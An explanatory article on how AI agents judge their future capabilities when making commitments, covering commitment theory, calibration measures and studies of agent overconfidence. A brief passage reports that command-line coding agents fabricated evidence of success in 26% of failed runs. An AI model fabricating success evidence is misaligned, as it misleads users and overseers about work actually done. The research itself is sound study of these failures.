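# How AI systems judge and state their own future capabilities when they make commitments

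## What is an AI system's commitment, and what can it get wrong about itself?

An AI system makes a commitment when it says or agrees that it will do something later and another party may rely on that. A chatbot does this when it agrees to remember a preference for next time. Agents do it constantly. An agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a code editor or a calendar. People now give agents jobs that last for hours, ask when the work will be ready, and go away. In making each commitment, the system forecasts what it will be able to do, and that forecast can be wrong. The ideas for describing such errors come mostly from older work in the philosophy of promising, the computer science of programs that deal with one another, and the statistics of forecasting.

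Suppose a user writes to a coding agent, "Fix this bug by tonight and message me when it is done," and the agent answers "Yes." That answer amounts to roughly these claims:

- the agent can find the cause of the bug and write a correct fix;
- it can open the code, run the tests and save the change;
- it will keep running, or will start again, for as long as the work takes;
- the work fits into the hours before tonight and into whatever the user is willing to pay;
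- it has some channel for reaching a user who has left the conversation;
- it will be able to tell a real fix from an apparent one;
- it will stay with the job, remember the message, and send it only if the fix is real.

The user needs all of these claims to hold, so a plain "yes" is a stronger forecast than it sounds. The claims cover skill, means, cost and follow-through. If each of these four has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the user has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting both the fix and the message by tonight.

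### Skill, means, cost and follow-through

Skill is the model's own ability to do a task, such as fixing this bug, given the code and enough time. It mostly stays the same when the model is used in a different product.

An agent's means of keeping a commitment can differ between deployments because they depend on the set-up, that is, the tools, memory, scheduler and running conditions the agent has in each one. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can schedule tasks in several ways. According to Anthropic, a task scheduled in the cloud runs even when the user's computer is off, but it cannot reach the files on that computer. A task scheduled in the desktop app can reach them, but Anthropic warns that it runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* also describes reminders that belong to a single working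 session and can expire. So "I'll check again tonight" may be true, false, or true only if the computer stays awake, and the model often has no way of knowing which. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators give a model descriptions of its tools but almost never tell it whether it will run again after its reply ends. The paper defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the set-up can carry out.

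Whether an agent can do a task is a separate question from how much time and money it will need. An agent may be able to fix the bug but need until tomorrow afternoon, or run out of budget first. Experiments often combine these limits with skill in a single measure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chance of success on long programming tasks, where success meant finishing within 70 tool uses. They found that this limit rarely constrained the models, but a user's real deadline may well constrain an agent.

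The last problem is follow-through, when the agent has the skill, means and time to act but doesn't. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) scripted a workplace chat in which an agent had promised a colleague some small action, such as booking a room, once a condition held. The agent had the right tool, a later message announced that the condition now held, and nobody had cancelled the promise. Across six models, the agent still failed to act in 8% to 64% of runs. Some of these failures occurred because one request left out the text that the agent was supposed to post, so some models asked for it instead of posting. The other failures look like forgetting.

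The AI model that agrees to do a task may not be the one that does the work, because a provider can replace it with a newer version halfway through a long job. Whether the commitment still holds after the change depends on who made it, and answering that requires a more exact account of what a commitment consists of.

### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists who study multiagent systems (programs with different owners that have to cooperate) worked out such an account long before language models. For Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, a commitment relates a debtor, who owes something, to a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. It also has a discharge condition, which says what must come about, and a context group, whose norms apply and which settles disputes. Tang and colleagues build on this tradition and write a commitment as

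c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the commitment.

In this form, the bug request contains two commitments. The agent unconditionally owes the user a fix by tonight, and it owes the user a message if the bug is fixed. Fornara and Colombetti (2002) follow commitments from conditional to active and then to fulfilled or violated. If the fix fails, the condition for the message is never met, so the second commitment never becomes active and staying silent does not violate it. The user, however, cannot tell a failed fix from a forgotten message. The user presumably wanted a message tonight either way, and a careful agent would have accepted the request in those terms.

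The action also needs an exact description. Singh requires that the state of the world, not anyone's opinion, determine whether the debtor has delivered. He contrasts a commitment to make the sky green with a commitment to make it look green to the creditor. "The bug is gone" and "the tests pass" differ in the same way. An agent that commits to fixing the bug but checks only that the tests pass can report success in good faith while the bug remains.

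Singh allows the debtor to be a group, which can keep its identity while its members change. He also lists delegation, an operation that moves the debtor's role to another party. Either idea gives a workable account of what happens to a commitment when the model is replaced. If the debtor is the agent as deployed (model, software and stored memory), the promise survives the replacement and the new model inherits it. The forecast behind the promise transfers less well, because the old model was in effect predicting the skill of a successor it had no information about.

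Release is the part people most easily overlook. In Singh's scheme, a debtor who cancels a commitment is in effect backing out, but if the creditor releases the debtor, the outcome counts as neither success nor failure. Philosophers describe the same asymmetry in human promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) traces to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the view that a promise gives its recipient temporary authority over what the promiser does in that matter. Roth, in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, adds that this authority gives the recipient some responsibility, possibly unwanted, to use it when appropriate.

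Wei and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for agents that serve a whole team. Only the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy allows may release a promise. Rank alone does not let a manager cancel a promise made to somebody else. Models do not reliably follow this rule without being told to. With no policy in their instructions, two of the larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped a promise in 89% and 83% of runs when an uninvolved colleague directly cancelled it, compared with 31% and 17% when nobody had cancelled it. With a one-paragraph policy, both mostly consulted the creditor instead.

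None of this requires settling whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later retrospective, Singh argues that a commitment is a public relation between parties and can exist regardless of what either has in mind. His example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It owes every passenger a seat but cannot have the goal of seating them all. The airline is not necessarily deceiving anyone, because it may have good evidence that at least 20 passengers won't turn up. An agent that accepts more work than it could finish if everything went badly is in a similar position, though the airline, unlike the agent, has usually calculated the odds.

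### Promises, estimates, offers and statements of ability

Agents produce several kinds of sentence that resemble commitments. "I'll have it fixed by six" is a promise. "This should take about two hours" is an estimate, "Want me to fix it?" is an offer, and "I can fix Python bugs" states an ability.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a prediction has to fit the world, while the point of a promise is to commit the speaker to a course of action. An agent that estimates two hours for a five-hour job is simply mistaken, but if it promises to deliver by six o'clock and delivers at nine, it has failed to do something it owed. Singh similarly distinguishes practical commitments, to bring something about, from dialectical ones, to stand behind a claim that something is so. On his view, an estimate binds its maker only in the dialectical sense.

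Wording alone often doesn't show whether a statement is an estimate or a promise. "It will be done by six" can be either. Singh notes that human trades settle such cases by convention: a stockbroker's price quote reports the last known trade, while a shop's quote is an offer to sell. Such an offer might be good for perhaps 30 days between businesses, or a minute for an airline fare. No such convention seems to exist yet for an agent's "about two hours", and users who plan their evening around it are treating an estimate as a promise.

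Offers are harder to classify. Singh models an offer as a conditional commitment, in which the seller owes the goods if the buyer accepts. Tang and colleagues detect offers but count them separately from promises, because an offer waits for the user's next message, and the agent is certain to run again when that message arrives. They exclude statements of ability, suggestions to the user and polite closings. Excluding statements of ability seems right for counting promises, but these statements can still do harm. A user who reads "I can set reminders" will probably ask for one, and the statement can be false in the same way as the promise that follows it.

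### Putting numbers on a forecast

If an AI system gives a probability of success instead of a bare "yes", the user can tell a near-certainty from a gamble, and researchers can score the system over many tasks. The scores measure different qualities, so a system can do well on one and badly on another, as a small example shows.

In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, five succeed. Model A gives each task an 80% chance of success. Model B gives a 70% chance to the five that succeed and 30% to the five that fail.

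*Overconfidence* is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. For A it is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. B's forecasts average 50%, so its overconfidence is zero.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. A calibrated model succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. B is not calibrated, even though its average is perfect, because it succeeds at all of its 70% tasks and none of its 30% tasks. Its estimates are 30 points too low in the first group and 30 points too high in the second, and these errors cancel in the average.

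*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the fraction of all success-failure pairs in which the success received the higher probability, with each tie counting as half. B ranks all 25 pairs here correctly and scores 1, while A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

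The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. A's score is (5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.34. B is off by 0.3 every time, so its score is 0.3² = 0.09.

| | Model A: always 80% | Model B: 70% or 30% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Average calibration gap | 30 points | 30 points | 0 |
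| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The last column shows a forecaster that forecasts 50% for every task. It is perfectly calibrated on these tasks but doesn't help a user choose among them. Although B is badly calibrated, a user who delegates only the tasks B rates above 50% will see no failures. Using A's forecasts, the same user would delegate all ten tasks.

Comparing Brier scores across task sets of different difficulty requires some care. If a model succeeds at only one task in ten and answers 10% every time, it scores 0.09, which is as good as B's score, even though its answers don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from the ones it won't.

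### Before the attempt and after it

All these measures apply to both after-the-fact and in-advance confidence. After-the-fact confidence is a model's probability that an answer it has already produced is right. In-advance confidence is the probability of success it states before attempting a task. A commitment has to rest on in-advance confidence, but Barkan and colleagues note that researchers have studied it much less.

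A model that reasons at length before it replies may solve a short task in that hidden reasoning and then "predict" a success it has already had. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues switched off the reasoning on short tasks. In real use, an agent might do well to try a small job before promising to do it, but this isn't possible with a job that takes several hours.

Asking a language model whether it will know an answer goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They distinguished P(True), the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct, from P(IK), for "I know", the probability it gives to answering a question correctly before any answer is proposed. To train P(IK), they had a model answer each trivia question 30 times with some randomness. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training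 data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". An extra output added to the model then learned to predict the label from the question alone. They also tried asking the model in words, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped that version.

On new trivia questions, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. On arithmetic, which this training had not covered, its AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. The model could already rank unfamiliar problems well, but it could not yet assign them sensible probabilities. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data lowered the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042. On a task of guessing the last word of a passage, training on trivia alone gave a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than answering 50%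 every time, because the model gave nearly everything a low probability.

These results come from a 2022 model, but the concept is still used. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors (2026)* estimates P(IK) as the share of correct answers among 20 attempts at a question. This is the model's actual success rate, which Kadavath and colleagues called the ground truth, rather than the model's forecast of that rate.

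A model could also score well on P(IK) without self-knowledge, by learning which questions are hard for anyone. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, and found that each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other model's.

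## Can a model tell beforehand whether it will succeed, and does it decline work it would fail?

Kadavath and colleagues got good forecasts of success by training an extra output to make them. A deployed agent usually has no such output, so a user has to ask for a forecast in words. Barkan and colleagues asked for such forecasts on 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public set of coding tasks that come with tests. They asked each model for the percentage chance that it would solve the problem in one attempt, and told it not to solve the problem. They also warned it that taking on such a problem later and failing would be a very costly mistake. In a separate session, the same model wrote the code, and the tests showed whether it had succeeded.

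Switching off the newer models' private reasoning ensured that they made these forecasts before attempting the tasks. But it also means the results describe the models in a mode that few people would use for real work, which the paper acknowledges as a significant limitation.

In a test of Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on coding tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking tasks by their own likelihood of success. More capable models made better forecasts only in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest and ranking seemed to improve as well. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models.

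### The break-even rule

How much an inflated forecast matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a job brings a gain g if the agent succeeds and a loss l if it fails, and the chance of success is p. On average, accepting is worth p·g − (1 − p)·l. Declining is worth nothing, so the agent should accept only if

p > l / (g + l)

If a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, accepting a job is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 50%. A model that gives itself a 70% chance expects to gain 70 − 30 = 40 cents per job, so it accepts. If its real chance is 40%, it loses 60 − 40 = 20 cents per job on average.

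The same error can be harmless. If failure costs $4, the threshold rises to 80% and the overconfident model declines, as it should. If failure costs 25 cents, the threshold is 20%, and accepting is right even though the real chance of success is 40%. Overconfidence changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the real chance and the stated one, which in this example happens when failure costs between about 67 cents and $2.33. Each attempt also costs money for computing, whether or not it succeeds. If that cost is c, the threshold rises to (l + c) / (g + l).

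For a commitment, l should include whatever the user loses by relying on the agent, such as an evening spent waiting for a fix that never comes. The agent often has no information about the size of that loss.

### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues put models in the position of a contractor who can turn work down. Each trial ran as follows:

1. The instructions told the model to maximise its profit, to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, and to treat an earlier failure as a sign of overconfidence.
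2. The model saw a coding task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. It replied with a percentage chance of success and a yes or no.
3. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. If it declined, it learned nothing about how it would have done.
4. It saw its running profit and received the next offer, with the whole history still in view, until it had seen nine contracts.

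The researchers used 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so that every model had a 50% chance on every contract. For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit these groups. Nine contracts, each solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and the experiment ran each pattern once. A model that had just failed three times therefore couldn't infer from those failures whether the fourth task was solvable, only that it failed more often than it expected.

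If a model accepts a fraction a of the solvable contracts and a fraction b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is (a − b)/2 dollars. A model that accepts every contract, or half of them at random, earns nothing, while one with perfect foresight earns 50 cents. Suppose a model ranks tasks fairly well but accepts nearly everything, say 98% of the solvable contracts and 92% of the unsolvable ones. It earns 3 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents, although it may be no better at telling the tasks apart.

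By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 was given the same kind of record but barely changed its forecasts or acceptance rate, so its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn considerably more, while Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet model. No model became realistic about its chances, and even on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%.

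Sonnet's forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate did. The models were risk averse: they would bet a dollar to win a dollar only when they forecast clearly better than even odds. If many of a model's forecasts are just above its threshold for accepting, a small drop pushes many contracts below it. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly dropped, so none of its contracts fell below the threshold. It remains unexplained why similar failures lowered Sonnet's forecasts but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

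These contracts were also easier to sort than ordinary work. Every tested model could do the solvable tasks and none could do the others, so a model with a good sense of what is hard for language models in general could have sorted them. Real work includes many jobs that one model can do and another can't, or that the same model completes only on some attempts.

### Rational decisions from inflated forecasts

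Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally, given their own forecasts. They grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far and looked in each group for the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. From the thresholds they then worked out how much each level of wealth w was worth to the model, its utility u(w). At the threshold p\* the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

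p\* · u(w + 1) + (1 − p\*) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

For example, suppose a model with no profit yet requires at least a 70% chance of success. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 ≈ −2.3, so losing the first dollar counts more than twice as much as winning one. Utility rose with wealth for every model, as it should for a rational agent.

The last result is weaker than it looks, because any threshold strictly between 0% and 100% gives a rising utility in that equation, so the models could hardly have failed this check. The evidence for rationality is the consistency of the thresholds. It is strongest for models that declined a fair number of contracts, because a model that accepts everything fits a very low threshold perfectly. The finding still helps explain why some models lost money. They were mostly following their forecasts, which were too high. Their caution helped a little,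 since requiring a stated 70% chance of success is sensible for a model that succeeds less often than it forecasts.

### Newer models are not all overconfident

Two studies asked models to forecast their success on longer tasks that take an agent many steps. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used jobs done by typing commands in a terminal, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone, and the researchers measured its actual success rate over 32 attempts per task. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of fixing each of 93 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite collection.

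| Study and tasks | Model | Success rate | Average forecast minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suvarna and colleagues, TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | +13 points |
| | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | +22 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | +38 |
| Suvarna and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) | GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | +15 |
| | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | +24 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | +41 |
| Fradkin and Krishnan, SWE-bench Lite | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | +12 |
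| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | −2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | −4 |
| | GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | −13 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | −14 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | −17 |

All three models in the terminal study were overconfident, and the two small ones (Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B) were far more so than GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another, Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once, so its forecasts sometimes reflected its limits.

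Models aren't always overconfident, since five of the six underestimated their success rates on the bug-fixing tasks, three of them by 13 points or more. One likely reason is that models adjust their forecasts too little for difficulty. Suvarna and colleagues found that every model lowered its forecast on the harder benchmark, but by less than its success rate fell. Such forecasts will be too high on hard tasks and may be too low on easy ones, and these bugs were fairly easy for the models, which could fix about four in five. The models may also have been forecasting a harder job than the one they got. The question they answered beforehand showed only the bug report and the commands for running the tests, but they made their attempts with a working command line, test feedback and room for revision.

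A model whose average forecast is accurate may also still be poor at predicting single tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan compared each model's Brier score with that of a forecaster who gives the model's overall success rate every time. Only the two Claude models beat this baseline, by 6% and 2%. GLM-5.2 probably wouldn't have beaten it in the terminal study. Its Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, while answering 72.8% for every task would have scored about 0.20, if each attempt counts as one outcome.

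Underestimating oneself can be expensive too. Fradkin and Krishnan turned the forecasts into bids in a simulated auction, where a model received a random price between $0 and $1 for a success and paid a $2 penalty for a failure. The lowest price at which a job breaks even is

(computing cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63% implies a minimum price of about $1.16, ignoring the small computing cost. That is more than the auction ever paid, and its actual success rate implies only 48 cents. It won just 5% of the auctions and earned less than a cent per task, but would have earned 39 cents if it had known exactly which bugs it could fix. Gemini's inflated forecast of 93% implies a bid of 15 cents. It won 85% of the auctions and made 30 cents per task, the most of any model. Overconfidence was profitable here because the model could do most of the jobs. On the harder terminal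 tasks, the same overconfidence would have led to penalties.

### Telling a model about its own record

To see whether models forecast better when shown their own record, Fradkin and Krishnan added each model's past pass rate and average stated confidence to the question. The average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169, but the average auction profit fell from 8.5 cents to 8.2. A model can learn from its track record how often it succeeds, but not which of the next ten tasks it will fail.

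A model can attempt about as many problems as it can solve and still misjudge which ones those are. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose, before answering a question, between solving it themselves and handing it to a stronger system. Without special training, the models tended to attempt questions they could not solve. After training on examples, one model attempted 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8% of the set. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, which is worse than the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting every problem.

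*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested more directly whether self-knowledge improves decisions. Wang measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight domains and labelled a domain weak for a model if the model scored below its own median. The models then received tasks with two parts from different domains, and they could go ahead alone, use a tool or pass the work on. Wang counted a confident failure when a model went ahead alone on a part in one of its weak domains and got it wrong.

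| What the model received | Confident failures in weak domains |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 60.0% |
| The task and its own scores by domain | 60.5% |
| The scores and an instruction on how to use them | 51.4% |
| No choice: an outside program routed work by the scores | 14.3% |

The scores alone made no difference to how often the model failed confidently. The instruction reduced these failures somewhat, and taking the decision away from the model reduced them most. But much of that last drop follows from the definition, because a model that isn't allowed to go ahead can't fail confidently. The overall success rate is more informative. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when the helper who received the passed-on work was correct only about half the time, a real but much smaller gain. However, 38.7% of the handovers were unnecessary, because the model would not have failed at that work.

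The results don't fully support Wang's conclusion that only outside constraint is effective, because the instruction cut confident failures by nine points. The study included just one proprietary frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of its numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives 93.7% as the highest failure rate for a model without help, but the results table lists 100% for DeepSeek-V3.

It also found that on 112 tasks combining two domains, every model had average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. This gap matters for any commitment to a job with several parts.

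Agents also go ahead when the obstacle is plain. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents often continued with tasks for which they lacked a necessary capability. No model was best both at completing the possible tasks and at stopping on the impossible ones. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), an agent identified what was blocking it in 54 of 64 terminal tasks but met the paper's strict standard for handling the problem in only 26.

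### Is the stated probability the one a model acts on?

Models gave all of these forecasts when asked for a number, but their choices might depend on something other than the number they state. The contract experiment cannot rule this out, because each model wrote its percentage and its decision in the same line. After "80%", "no" would have been an odd continuation, whatever would otherwise have guided the decision.

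Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models with a Delegate Game instead of asking them for a number. In the game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is to get as many right as possible between them. An earlier test had recorded which questions the model could answer alone. A model with some usable sense of its own knowledge should delegate the ones it got wrong. Ackerman then removed the effect of surface clues, such as topic and question length, that might make a question look hard to anyone.

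Many models passed this test, but only weakly. The correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Clues about general difficulty often predicted the choices as well or better, and some of these clues were misleading. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. A team scored higher than its better member would have alone in only two cases, both involving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also learned to decline contracts. An interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, lists GPT-4.1 among the models that answered too often. Each of these two models behaved similarly in both experiments, which suggests that the contract results weren't merely a product of asking for a percentage.

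*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence a model stated with the probability it internally assigned to its chosen answer. The researchers gave four models multiple-choice trivia questions, recorded both measures, and later offered the same questions with an option not to answer. Each measure helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other, although stated confidence was the poorer guide to whether the answer was right.

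The researchers also intervened inside one model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding a pattern of activity associated with high or low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This drop is less decisive than its size suggests, because they derived the pattern from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so adding it should discourage abstention.

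*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) conflicts most sharply with the contract experiment. Models earned one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining. Answering therefore breaks even when the chance of being right is λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, and they kept answering almost every question. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little.

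The two findings are compatible, because Barkan and colleagues never changed the stakes. A model that always accepts contracts when its stated chance of success is above 70% looks rational if each contract gains or loses $1, but reckless if a failure costs $100. The contract experiment showed that models have fairly steady thresholds, but not that they change them when failure becomes more expensive. Models can change their thresholds when someone supplies the new one. GPT-4o abstained more as Kumaran and colleagues raised the percentage it had to reach before answering, though Gemma needed a reworded instruction before it would respond properly. Models may have trouble working out the threshold from the penalty.

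A developer can also ask a model for its confidence and have ordinary software use that number to decide whether to submit the answer. Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have changed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers. GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.69 to almost zero, and a model that answers nothing scores zero. Gemini 3 Flash would have improved from −0.52 to only −0.17, because its stated confidence averaged 89% and was off by about 50 percentage points.

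## Do a model's estimates improve as the work goes on?

Before a job starts, an agent has little more than the task description to base its forecast on. Once it has read the code and tried a fix, it has much better evidence. If its estimate improves with that evidence, the agent can warn the user about a failing commitment while there is still time to act. A user who hears at three in the afternoon, rather than at eleven at night, that the fix won't be ready tonight can still ask a colleague for help.

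The break-even rule for accepting a job shows how much the timing matters. Partway through, the agent has already spent some of the computing cost, so only the remaining cost c′ counts. Stopping also prevents only l′, the part of the loss that the user can still avoid. Continuing beats stopping if

p > (l′ + c′) / (g + l)

Suppose success is worth $10 to the user and failure costs $10. With $2 of computing ahead, the agent needs a 60% chance of success to start. Halfway through, with $1 of computing left and the user still able to make other plans, it needs 55%. Late in the evening, when the user can't avoid any of the loss and 20 cents of computing remain, it needs 1%. An agent that gives itself a 30% chance should stop at the halfway point, but might as well carry on in the evening. It can also warn the user and keep working, which will often be better than stopping or carrying on without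 a warning.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of command-line coding agents, found that most failed runs continued long after success had become unattainable, and that in 26% of them the agent fabricated evidence of success.

Some obstacles leave little doubt that an agent can't finish a job without help. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) marks the exact step at which a coding agent has seen enough to stop and ask for outside help. For example, if the agent discovers that it can't write to the disk, it can't save any fix. Most failures are less obvious, and the agent has to judge its chances from how the work is going.

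### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues expected models to forecast better as they became familiar with a task. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, with ten OpenAI and Claude models (counting different reasoning settings of one model separately). Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, it received a count of the calls it had used and gave the percentage chance that it would resolve the issue. It gave one last estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not whether they resolved the issue.

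Most of the models did not improve as expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better after submitting than after their first tool call. The models that reasoned privately before answering did no better than the others, even though this experiment let them reason and the ones on short tasks did not.

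The Sonnet models' ability to rank tasks improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to confidence rising quickly on tasks the models went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. For example, a model that starts at about 70% on every task might reach 90% on the future successes and 75% on the future failures after 15 calls. After 50 calls it might be at 92% and 90%, which barely distinguishes the two groups. The most useful time to ask such a model was therefore early in the work. Several Sonnet models recovered some of the lost ability when they looked back at their submitted work.

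Part of the rise in average confidence may come from how the researchers calculated the average. When a model submitted its work before the 70th call, they carried its last estimate forward through the remaining steps. If models are most confident just before they submit, the average rises as more runs finish. But this method can't explain why the ranking got worse, which is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the estimates as a warning.

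### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates from different stages of the same jobs. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a hard set of programming jobs that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all of them. A separate copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success from one of these kinds of evidence:

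- before the work, the task description and the existing code, which the copy could read but not run;
- during the work, the record of the attempt up to 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps;
- after the work, the finished change, again without running any tests.

In a variation on the last condition, the copy had to look for bugs in the finished change before giving its estimate. The table shows the average stated chance of success, with the AUROC in brackets.

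| When the copy gave its estimate | GPT-5.2 Codex (succeeded on 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| At 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| At 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
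| After looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

GPT-5.2 Codex estimated, on average, a 73% chance that a finished change was correct, but only 35% were. Gemini's estimates of success before the work were so high, at 99%, that they could hardly distinguish one task from another.

Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. At the three-quarter mark, Claude's average confidence was 10 points below its real success rate. Confidence fell about equally whether the run was heading for success or failure, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within about 5 points throughout, so the falling averages alone would give the misleading impression that the models were becoming more realistic. Claude's drops were weakly correlated with the outcome, but in the wrong direction. Its confidence fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and by 38 on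 runs that failed. A user who stopped Claude whenever its confidence fell sharply would have been at least as likely to stop a run that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but only 22 of its attempts succeeded, too few to measure such a change precisely.

When the copy saw the finished change instead of the unfinished work, its confidence rose again, in Claude's case from 17% to 61%. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimate beforehand was 45%, on the grounds that the agent might not know the setting's exact name without looking it up elsewhere. After seeing the code, the copy said the logic seemed sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

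In line with this explanation, all three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information beforehand. The evidence for this difference is weak. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). Kaddour and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that the difference went the same way for all three models, but the models attempted the same 100 tasks, so their results are not independent.

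The sample is large enough to show that the models were overconfident. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate every time would have given Brier scores of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' best scores from before or after the work were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

### Looking for bugs and correcting the numbers

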